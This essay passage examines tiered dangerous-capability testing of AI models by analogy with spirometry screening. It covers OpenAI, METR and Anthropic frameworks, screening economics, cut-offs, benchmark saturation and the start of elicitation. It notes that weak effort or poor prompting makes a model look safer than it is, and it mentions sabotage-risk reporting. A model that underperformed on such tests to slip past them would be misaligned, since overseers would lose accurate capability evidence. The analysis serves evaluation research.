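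In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while describing its older framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework again places automated tests before deployment and has experts validate the results, but it explains more clearly what some of the tests can show. Like the cybersecurity test HonestCyberEval, these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them does not necessarily mean that it has. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

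In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to update the older framework, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed those signs two weeks later. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework that would set out this requirement.

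The change matters for tiered testing because it moves the checks earlier. The 2025 procedure mostly screens models before release, although OpenAI can choose to test a version during development if it expects severe risks at that stage. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a screen just before release would have been too late.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

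Many developers build models that are well behind the best and can't afford expert studies of each one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that such a company can adapt, written by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It lets the developer treat a model as safe to build and release, at least as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below the leading models of early 2024 on general benchmarks, such as MMLU (knowledge questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
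- It scores well below those models and human experts on cheap benchmarks for dangerous abilities.
- The developer hasn't given it special training on chemical or biological data.

Once any one of these fails, the developer has to start full evaluations.

METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but provides reference scores to help developers choose them. On ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 percent and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 57.4 percent. A cautious developer might set the cut-off at 40 percent. METR recommends conservative cut-offs because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

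The template also combines scores cautiously, flagging a model if it reaches the cut-off on any benchmark. The Glady rule, by contrast, flags a patient only if both spirometry results meet its conditions.

The template lists eight benchmarks as its main examples. Suppose that each one, used alone, would flag half of all dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, that their errors are unrelated, and that the screen flags a model if any benchmark does. The chance that a dangerous model gets past all eight is 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent, so sensitivity is over 99 percent. The chance that a harmless model gets past all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent, so the screen would flag 57 percent of harmless models. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which would make both effects smaller, but adding benchmarks would still catch more dangerous models and send more harmless ones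 for expensive tests.

Under METR's template, a clean result certifies the model, as it can at OpenAI. METR has a stronger justification because its template is for models substantially behind both the cutting edge and any model known to be hazardous. If a model is generally weaker than others that have been widely used without catastrophe, it was unlikely to be dangerous even before testing. As when spirometry is used to screen a healthy workforce for restriction, most of the reassurance comes from the low starting probability rather than the test.

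That argument depends on the comparison models being safe. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks. Being behind the frontier was a fairly good sign of safety then, but it is a much weaker one now that a leading model has reached Critical. Many new models will fail the cut-offs from early 2024, and developers may be tempted to raise the cut-offs to match today's frontier. It would be safer to tie them to a particular model that has done well in expensive testing.

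METR also asks developers to forecast how much more training it would take for their models to exceed the cut-offs. Developers would report these forecasts to an outside auditor every three to six months, so that they have time before release to prepare for any full evaluations they need.

The full evaluations use tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do. Testers try hard to get the model to succeed, including by training it further and giving it better tools. If it still fails, they have good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. If they can't rule the ability out, the developer must add safeguards or halt development and deployment until they are in place.

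The developer repeats this process at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the *effective compute* of the last model it fully evaluated. METR warns that this part of the template may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

### Anthropic's two-step assessment and what replaced it

Effective compute was also central to the procedure Anthropic used until February 2026. This measure expresses a model's performance as an amount of training computation. A fourfold increase means the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the computation. A developer could achieve this by using four times as much computation, or twice as much with training methods that are twice as efficient.

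Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, began with a *preliminary assessment* to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a *comprehensive assessment*. It was if either of two things had happened:

- Its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in fields relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had built up.

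Anthropic based the second trigger on elapsed time because it had no good way to measure how much these techniques added. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither trigger had been met. Otherwise the policy required no further testing.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last one to be fully assessed, not just with the previous model, so small increases added up. Suppose that each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured from the last full assessment, the increase is 2.3 times after two models, 3.4 after three and 5.1 after four, so the fourth model passes the fourfold threshold and triggers a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of these steps would have reached the threshold, and only the six-month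 rule would have triggered a full test.

A preliminary assessment of this sort measures change rather than danger, and a clean result extends an earlier verdict to a slightly better model. Similarly, a doctor doesn't repeat a lung-volume test when a patient's spirometry has hardly changed. The method is weakest when the predecessor was only just below the capability threshold, since even a threefold increase might then cross it. Anthropic therefore let the officer limit further training in such cases to less than the usual fourfold increase.

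For the comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, run tests giving strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker would not have the resources to draw those skills out, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round. They were supposed to finish within about a month.

If Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, adopting stronger safeguards and testing for the next threshold up. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out.

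One threshold, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, had a test that was easier to run. The company considered it enough to show that a model could not yet perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This is sensible, since a model that fails at such tasks could not replace a researcher, but the test stops being useful once models succeed. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and had committed to doing the same for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

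The first version of the policy called for full evaluations every three months rather than six. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic judged that the delay had improved the results. Triggering full evaluations too often can therefore make them worse, because the same few specialists have to run them in a hurry.

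Anthropic dropped the two-step assessment when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect that July, does not include it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now says it can't by itself follow everything it recommends for the industry, because less careful competitors might move ahead.

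Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, plus any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of discovering that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has analyzed.

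Capability evaluations still supply evidence for these reports, but the policy no longer describes a cheap test that can end the inquiry. Anthropic does some analysis of every publicly released model, though it may treat similar models as a group. Outsiders have less to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable", whereas "fourfold" was a number, even if Anthropic had trouble measuring it.

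Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It had already dropped fixed tests in 2024, saying they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. Instead of a numerical trigger, it offers more outside scrutiny. An outside organization will check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic must also get an external review of any Risk Report that covers a model past its automated research threshold and from which it has cut information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

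### Filters that come before any test

Regulators can sort models even earlier, by the amount of computation used to train them. OpenAI says that its governance framework, unlike its Preparedness Framework, depends on specific compute thresholds in law. The governance framework covers "frontier" models as California defines them and models with "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act.

Compute is attractive as a filter because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. OpenAI points out that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before, so two models trained with similar compute may differ considerably in capability. A small model trained on biological data could also fall below a compute threshold, which is presumably one reason METR's template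 has a separate question about such data. Anthropic's old policy partly addressed the problem by adding a six-month time trigger to its compute trigger.

Developers can also reduce testing by relying on a model's similarity to one already assessed. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It also makes an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. If the assessment of the earlier model missed something, the mistake carries over to every model exempted on the basis of that assessment.

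The Preparedness Framework has a similar shortcut for models that OpenAI makes from one already found to be below High. These include *distilled* models, which are usually smaller and learn to imitate the original, and *quantized* models, which store its weights less precisely. They ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. Such an increase is hard to notice without testing.

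The governance framework partly addresses this problem with "lighter-touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised report. But OpenAI says only that it may run these tests "from time to time," so a given update may go unchecked.

The table compares the written procedures. Anthropic's version 2.2 is no longer in force.

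| Procedure | What triggers the first tier | What triggers the second tier | What a clean first result permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Planned release of a frontier model, or a significant change to an existing one | The advisory group's discretion, whether or not a score crosses its indicative threshold | The group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action |
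| OpenAI, lighter-touch checks (May 2026) | An updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed; optional | Signs that the model needs more safeguards or a new report | The existing report and safeguards can stand |
| METR, template for developers behind the frontier | Development and planned deployment of the company's most advanced models | Any one benchmark reaching its cut-off, or special training on chemical or biological data; afterwards, fourfold effective compute or six months | The developer may treat the model as safe to build and release |
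| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Routine checks on new and existing models | Fourfold effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or the officer's decision | No further testing; the last full assessment still applies |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No separate first tier; a Risk Report every three to six months | A separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" public model or a significantly riskier internal one | No clearance by a cheap test; public models still go into the next Risk Report |

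## Deciding which models to screen and where to set the cut-off

AI developers don't report how often their cheap tests are wrong, so this section uses spirometry's error rates for a hypothetical AI screen. The screen has a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, the same as a low FVC had in the hospital records that Aaron, Dales and Cardinal examined. Real AI screens may be much better or much worse, but their results would still shift in the same direction if dangerous models became more common.

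### What a result means as danger becomes more common

Suppose a website hosting other people's models screens 1,000 of them. A model is "dangerous" if it has reached the capability threshold and "harmless" if it hasn't.

| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Dangerous, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | Dangerous, cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
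| 10 (1%) | 8.6 | 168.3 | 821.7 | 1.4 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 120 (12%) | 103.2 | 149.6 | 730.4 | 16.8 | 41% | 97.8% |
| 500 (50%) | 430 | 85 | 415 | 70 | 83% | 86% |
| 900 (90%) | 774 | 17 | 83 | 126 | 98% | 40% |

When 1 percent of models are dangerous, only about one flag in twenty is correct, and a cleared model has about one chance in 590 of being dangerous. That chance rises to one in 44 when 12 percent of models are dangerous, and to one in seven when 50 percent are. At 90 percent, most cleared models are dangerous. The screen's accuracy is the same in each case, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety as models approach a threshold, because more of them are dangerous.

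Working with odds gives the same answers without a table. A flag from this screen multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.86 ÷ 0.17, or about five, and a clean result divides them by 0.83 ÷ 0.14, or about six. Even odds therefore become about one to six after a clean result.

Even if a screen has cleared several generations of weak models without a disaster, the developer has little evidence of how well the screen will work on stronger ones.

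For a single new model, prevalence means the probability, before any testing, that the model is dangerous. The developer has to estimate this from earlier models and from how it trained the new one. For frontier models, the probability can be very high. The trade publication TechInformed reported that OpenAI was planning as if each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, after scores on hacking exercises rose from 27 to 76 percent in a few months. OpenAI later treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. If a first-line test put a successor to these models below High, that result would probably be wrong.

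The open question is now whether models cross the next threshold, where the probabilities are harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict, partly because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of its weaknesses. The second verdict is therefore about as uncertain as the first.

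### When a cheap first test pays

A developer that gives every model the deep test pays its full cost each time. One that screens first pays for the screen, then for deep tests on the flagged models, and also bears, or makes others bear, the expected loss from dangerous models that the screen clears. Per model, screening first is the cheaper choice if:

cost of screen + share flagged × cost of deep test + prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × expected loss from a miss < cost of deep test

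Moving the testing costs to one side gives the rule in a more useful form:

(1 − share flagged) × cost of deep test − cost of screen > prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × expected loss from a miss

The left side is the money saved on testing, and the right side is the price of the extra misses.

Suppose the screen costs $10,000 and the deep test $1 million. Both figures are invented, but the second is not unreasonably high. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a "gold standard" trial in which untrained people try to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with AI help. Every participant gets $50,000 to spend over three months. With 40 participants, those budgets alone would total $2 million.

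At 1 percent prevalence the screen flags 17.7 percent of models, so it avoids 82.3 percent of the deep tests. That saves $823,100 per model, or $813,100 after paying for the screen. The chance that a model is dangerous and the screen misses it is 0.01 × 0.14, or 0.0014. Dividing the saving by that chance gives the break-even loss, about $580 million per miss. Screening first is the better choice if a miss is expected to cost less than that.

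| Prevalence | Share flagged | Saving per model | Break-even loss per miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17.7% | $813,100 | $580 million |
| 12% | 25.3% | $737,200 | $44 million |
| 50% | 51.5% | $475,000 | $6.8 million |
| 90% | 79.1% | $199,000 | $1.6 million |

The break-even loss falls much faster than the saving because misses become much more common. At 50 percent prevalence the screen still saves more than half as much money as at 1 percent, but it misses 50 times as many dangerous models.

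The loss in the rule already accounts for the chance that a miss leads to harm, since many dangerous models would never be used for anything terrible. METR suggests that a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If a catastrophe costs $10 billion, screening first is worthwhile at 1 percent prevalence as long as a missed model has less than about a 6 percent chance of causing it. At 50 percent prevalence, that chance must be below about one in 1,500. Nobody can estimate such small chances with much confidence, so I would not want to base a release on the claim that the true figure is one in 2,000.

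The rule also assumes that the deep test is perfect. If the deep test misses a fifth of dangerous models, each break-even figure rises by a quarter, because some of the dangerous models that the screen lets through would have passed the deep test anyway. The cost of the deep test should also include delay. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one outside assessment of biological risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

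The result depends heavily on whose losses the calculation includes, because people outside the developer suffer most of the harm from a miss. At 50 percent prevalence, a developer that expects to bear a tenth of the loss would keep relying on the screen until a miss cost society $68 million, ten times the break-even point when everyone's losses are counted.

For many small developers, the realistic alternative to screening is no testing at all. Compared with that, screening every model and deep-testing those flagged costs $186,900 per model at 1 percent prevalence and catches 0.86 percent of models, so it is worth doing if each catch prevents a loss of more than about $22 million. Tiered testing is therefore better than both no testing and deep-testing every model when a miss costs between $22 million and $580 million at 1 percent prevalence, or between $1.2 million and $6.8 million at 50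 percent. Below these ranges testing isn't worth the money, and above them every model should get the deep test.

### Where to put the cut-off

Most AI screens produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off at which a model is flagged. A lower cut-off misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. Suppose harmless models average 40 points out of 100, dangerous ones average 60, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 49 then gives roughly the accuracy used so far. The table shows other cut-offs for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, with the same testing costs as before.

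| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Deep tests | Total cost if a miss costs $10 million | Total cost if a miss costs $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 31 | 129 | $448 million | $3.2 billion |
| 50 | 16 | 227 | $396 million | $1.8 billion |
| 45 | 7 | 371 | $448 million | $1.0 billion |
| 40 | 2 | 548 | $581 million | $790 million |
| No screen | 0 | 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

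If a miss costs $10 million, the best cut-off is 50. If it costs $100 million, the best of these is 40, even though half of harmless models would then get an expensive test they don't need.

Both answers come from giving a model the deep test whenever its chance of being dangerous, given its score, exceeds the cost of the deep test divided by the loss from a miss. With a $10 million loss, that threshold is 10 percent. The cut-off should therefore fall as dangerous models become more common. If half the models were dangerous instead of a tenth, the best cut-off for a $10 million loss would drop from 50 to 39. If dangerous models become more common with each generation, a developer that keeps the same cut-off accepts more risk each time.

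Developers rarely publish enough for anyone to check their choice of cut-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-tier framework whose preliminary tests include LAB-Bench and Cybench and whose later tests study harmful abilities in more depth. It criticizes the framework for not stating the scores that would trigger safeguards. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's reporting on o3, which matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to the High threshold but did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

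Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, thought Anthropic was right not to place Claude Mythos 5.2 above its higher biology threshold, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what higher score would have put it there. Without a stated number, a developer can decide that each new score is still not high enough. A published number still involves some judgment. Planned Obsolescence notes that an early OpenAI study of biological risk treated expert ratings of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, and that the researchers admitted this figure was fairly arbitrary.

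Chance affects test scores, so a cut-off needs a margin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 78 percent of a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. With only 41 problems, that score has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. A cautious developer would flag any model whose score fell within that margin of the cut-off.

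### Adding a second test

Another way to miss fewer dangerous models is to run two tests and flag any model that either test flags, as METR's template does with its benchmarks. If both tests are as accurate as the imaginary screen and their errors are unrelated, sensitivity rises to 98 percent (1 − 0.14 × 0.14) and specificity falls to 69 percent (0.83 × 0.83).

Using a second test gives a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than lowering the cut-off on one test, because the second test adds information. In the example with bell curves, a single test reached 98 percent sensitivity only when its specificity had fallen to 50 percent.

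The gain shrinks if both tests fail for the same reason. Suppose every automated test misses the same 10 percent of dangerous models because the testers gave them poor tools. Each test still catches 86 percent overall, so it misses about 4.4 percent of the remaining dangerous models. Two tests together miss 10.2 percent, so sensitivity rises only from 86 to about 90 percent, and adding more tests could never raise it above 90. If the false alarms are still unrelated, specificity falls to 69 percent as before, and with eight tests it would be about 22 percent. The developer would pay for many more deep tests and catch hardly any more dangerous models.

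Three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for GPT-6 Astra overlap. ExploitBench covers 41 weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. SEC-bench Pro draws on V8 and its Firefox counterpart, and 181 of the 869 challenges in ExploitGym involve V8. A model that is unusually good or bad with browser code would probably score unusually high or low on all three. SRE-Bench should add more new information because it tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, using 19 privately written programs.

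Two tests can also give false alarms for the same reason. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the weakness it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI thinks exposure to old weaknesses during training may have inflated the model's score. Scores on a second test built from old public weaknesses could be inflated in the same way, so agreement between the two tests would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

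### When every frontier model is flagged

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a benchmark *saturated* when many models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them well. A screen can stop being useful before its benchmark is saturated. If the cut-off is 40 percent and every new model scores at least 60, the screen flags them all, even though there is plenty of room for higher scores. The developer then spends $10,000 per model on the screen and saves nothing on deep tests.

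Many tests of dangerous abilities have reached or are close to this point. In biology, Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* that publicly described benchmarks saturate rapidly. A SecureBio researcher makes the same point in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* and adds that models have often overtaken human experts in the past two years.

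In cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task when given 30 tries at each. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes Anthropic's admission that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. It also solved 99.2 percent of SRE-Bench within four attempts, in the first system card to include that test.

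For automated AI research, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule out the next threshold. Anthropic relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that the survey became the main basis for the decision. When the screen could no longer clear the model, Anthropic therefore turned to the opinions of a small group of staff rather than a more expensive experiment. Those opinions may well be right, but they are hard for outsiders to check.

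The usual response is to build harder tests, but models can soon pass these too. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer."

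Zero Energy separated models on either side of the Critical threshold. The two models that OpenAI rated Critical succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical, failed every attempt. But the test probably can't separate those two models from their successors. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so nearly all the expense was in building the test. A test that costs $1 million to build works out to $10,000 per model if it screens 100 models before it stops being useful, but $500,000 per model if it screens only two. The second figure is more than the $485,000 in deep tests that the imaginary screen avoids per model at 50 percent prevalence.

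Making the questions harder without making them more realistic also brings back misses, much as raising the cut-off does. On FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Yet OpenAI's own experts watched the same model break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system with almost no human help, and OpenAI rated it Critical. A screen that flagged only models able to solve one of the seven hardest challenges would have cleared it.

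It may be cheaper to get more information from the old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how models solved tasks that they all got right, using earlier models for comparison, and found that this information still helped to predict performance on harder tasks. The Zero Energy results are consistent with this finding. Both successful models had perfect records, but GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took only 15.4. Such differences in speed can show that models are still improving, but speed alone can't show which models are safe to clear.

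### A thousand small models or four large ones

A test that is useless at the frontier can still work well for weaker models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of recent frontier models do not report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although Indian models get their strongest results there. Developers may omit these scores for reasons other than saturation, but the omission is a practical problem either way, because METR's template relies on reference scores from leading models. Those scores become dated if developers stop running the old tests on leading models.

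The savings from tiering are also greatest for weaker models. Compare 1,000 small fine-tuned models, 1 percent of them dangerous, with four frontier models that each have an even chance of being dangerous:

| | 1,000 small models | 4 frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep tests for all | $1 billion | $4 million |
| Screen first, then deep tests for flagged models | $187 million | $2.1 million |
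| Saving | $813 million | $1.9 million |
| Expected number of dangerous models missed | 1.4 | 0.28 |

Nobody would pay for the small-model program without screening, but someone might pay for it with screening. Screening the frontier models saves $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing them, and leaves about a one in four chance of clearing at least one dangerous model.

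The developer need not treat all 1,000 small models the same way. Suppose 50 of them had special training on biological data and six of the ten dangerous models are in this group, a prevalence of 12 percent. Sending all 50 straight to the deep test would cost about $37 million more than screening them first and would prevent 0.84 misses, or $44 million per miss prevented. Doing the same for the other 950 would cost about $1.4 billion per miss prevented. If a miss costs $100 million, the developer should deep-test the 50 and screen the rest.

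Many fine-tuned models come from the same original, so if the screen misses a dangerous ability in that original, it will probably miss it in most of the descendants too. A deep test of the original would cost only a few thousand dollars per descendant if the cost were spread across hundreds of them. The cheap screen could then look for descendants whose abilities had grown beyond the original's.

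## Getting full effort from the patient and from the model

Every cut-off assumes that the score reflects what the patient or model can do. Spirometry and capability tests both try to record the best performance, so a half-hearted blow or a badly prompted model produces too low a score. Lung laboratories have detailed rules for spotting a poor attempt. AI evaluators have good ways to get better performance from a model, but no agreed way to tell when they have done enough.

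### What counts as a good blow

The 2019 spirometry standard from the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society attributes most variation in results to patients who don't fill their lungs, stop blowing too soon or don't try equally hard each time. Much of the standard therefore concerns coaching. The operator demonstrates the test, urges the patient to take in "more, more, more" air, and watches the patient's face. Raised eyebrows, wide eyes or a quivering head suggest that the lungs are full, while a patient who looks comfortable can probably take in more.

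The operator and the software then check each blow for faults. These are the main requirements when a laboratory wants both FEV1 and FVC:

- The blow starts sharply. The air that escapes before the forceful part begins may not exceed 0.1 liters or 5 percent of FVC, whichever is greater.
- The patient doesn't cough in the first second, close the throat or let air leak around the mouthpiece.
- The patient doesn't stop early. People who empty their lungs too fast to meet the usual conditions for ending a blow can instead reach the same FVC several times.
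- The patient finishes with another full breath in. If this breath exceeds the blow by more than 0.1 liters or 5 percent, whichever is greater, the lungs weren't full at the start.

The final breath is a useful check because the fault it exposes doesn't show in the blow itself.

The laboratory reports the largest FEV1 and the largest FVC, even if they come from different blows, because an average would mix in the patient's weaker attempts. It also grades the session, using this scale for anyone over six:

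| Grade | Acceptable blows | Difference between the best two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 or more | Up to 0.15 liters |
| B | 2 | Up to 0.15 liters |
| C | 2 or more | Up to 0.20 liters |
| D | 2 or more | Up to 0.25 liters |
| E | 2 or more, or only 1 | Over 0.25 liters, or nothing to compare |
| U | None, but at least 1 is good enough to use with caution | Not applicable |
| F | None, and none usable | Not applicable |

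The grade shows how far a doctor can trust the numbers. It doesn't measure lung health, so someone with severe COPD can get an A.

A patient can blow consistently without full effort, although the standard treats close agreement between blows as the best sign of it. In *Enhancing procedural quality and efficiency of methacholine bronchial challenge tests*, nurses gave 41 patients extra training and coaching, while another 41 had the usual preparation. Both groups started with adequate spirometry, and average FVC then rose from 2.19 to 2.95 liters in the trained group and from 2.25 to 2.58 liters in the other. The researchers attribute the extra gain to better technique and effort, since nothing suggested that the patients' airways had improved. The final difference between the group averages, 0.37 liters, is more than twice what a grade A allows between blows.

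### How often clinics meet the standard

Ordinary clinics often fall well short of the two societies' criteria. *Quality of spirometry and related diagnosis in primary care* reports that only 13.4 percent of 149 tests met the full criteria, probably in their earlier version. Most tests were repeatable enough to pass, but the most common fault was a weak start to the blow, so many patients seem to have made the same mistake each time.

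Success rates are higher under a looser definition. *Should We Keep Pushing for a Spirometer in Every Doctor's Office?* (Enright, 2012) counts a session as good if it includes at least two acceptable blows, and reports success rates of 35 to 60 percent in primary care. Experienced technicians who tested responders to the World Trade Center attack averaged 80 percent, and some exceeded 90. Results also vary outside the clinic. *Assessment of forced spirometry quality in healthy adults* reports that 81 percent of its tests met the 2019 criteria, but cites a study of workplace testing in which 69.7 percent of tests were invalid.

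The testers seem to be a bigger problem than the patients. Enright mentions unpublished results from a project in which the success rate in the same adults rose from 60 percent to over 95 percent once testers were paid only for good tests. He also thinks regular feedback to technicians matters more than the length of their initial training. He would have doctors use a cheap pocket device to clear most smokers and send the rest to someone who does spirometry well.

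### Deliberately weak blows

Someone claiming compensation for damaged lungs has a reason to blow weakly. In *Are Pulmonary Fellows Able To Malinger Abnormal Pulmonary Function Tests?*, Nascimento, Madappa and colleagues asked doctors training as lung specialists to do one honest test and then try to fake disease. The doctors produced spirometry that looked like real illness, but they could not alter their lung volumes, their lungs' ability to transfer gas, or their results on oscillometry, which tests the airways during quiet breathing. This is only a short conference abstract, and lung doctors presumably fake better than most claimants, but it suggests another reason to confirm a low FVC with a lung-volume test.

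Bad testing can have the same effect as faking. *Pulmonary Function Data Used to Determine Asbestosis Impairment May Be Flawed* (Jensen, Crapo and Howell, 2005) examined 272 reports that a screening company working for claimants' lawyers had submitted in asbestos cases. In 8 percent of them, the company had reported a lower FVC than another reading from the same session. If it had used each person's largest reading, 14 percent of the claimants would have counted as normal. The researchers could discover this only because the files contained the other readings. Their study doesn't show that the claimants held back, and neither study measured how often a laboratory catches someone who does.

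### Which way the error goes

Nobody can blow out more air than their lungs hold. SpirXpert's *Poor performance* therefore advises that when a patient's blows are erratic, a normal FVC or FEV1 still rules out a serious defect, but a low one isn't reliable evidence of disease. Weak effort usually lowers FVC, which falsely suggests restriction. The patient then has a lung-volume test, which costs money but is likely to reveal the mistake.

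Spirometry can miss an obstruction if the patient stops blowing too early. Suppose a patient with obstruction blows out 1.3 liters in the first second and would reach 2.0 liters in all, a ratio of 0.65. If the patient stops at 1.8 liters, the ratio becomes 0.72, which is above the COPD cut-off of 0.7. Faulty equipment can also make results too high, for instance when moisture clogs a sensor.

Poor effort in spirometry lowers FVC and can make a healthy patient look ill, but poor effort on a dangerous-capability test usually makes an AI model look safer than it is. The screen may then clear a model that has the capability, and that model may never get the second test that would reveal it.

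The invented screen from earlier, with bell-curve scores and a cut-off of 50, is used on 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. With full effort, it misses 16 dangerous models and sends 227 models for deep tests. If poor prompting takes ten points off every score, it misses 50 dangerous models and sends only 71 models for deep tests. At $1 million per deep test, the developer saves $156 million and gets far fewer false alarms, but it could not tell from those results that the screen had become much worse. Lowering the cut-off by ten points would fix the problem, but only if the developer knew how many points poor prompting was taking off.

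A developer also has a commercial reason to welcome a low score, because a model below the threshold needs fewer safeguards. The payment scheme Enright describes suggests a partial remedy. Developers could pay outside testers for the quality of their work, regardless of the model's score.

### Getting the best performance from a model

*Elicitation* is the AI equivalent of coaching. The first step is usually to deal with refusals, either by testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, which rarely refuses, or by adjusting the score to account for them.

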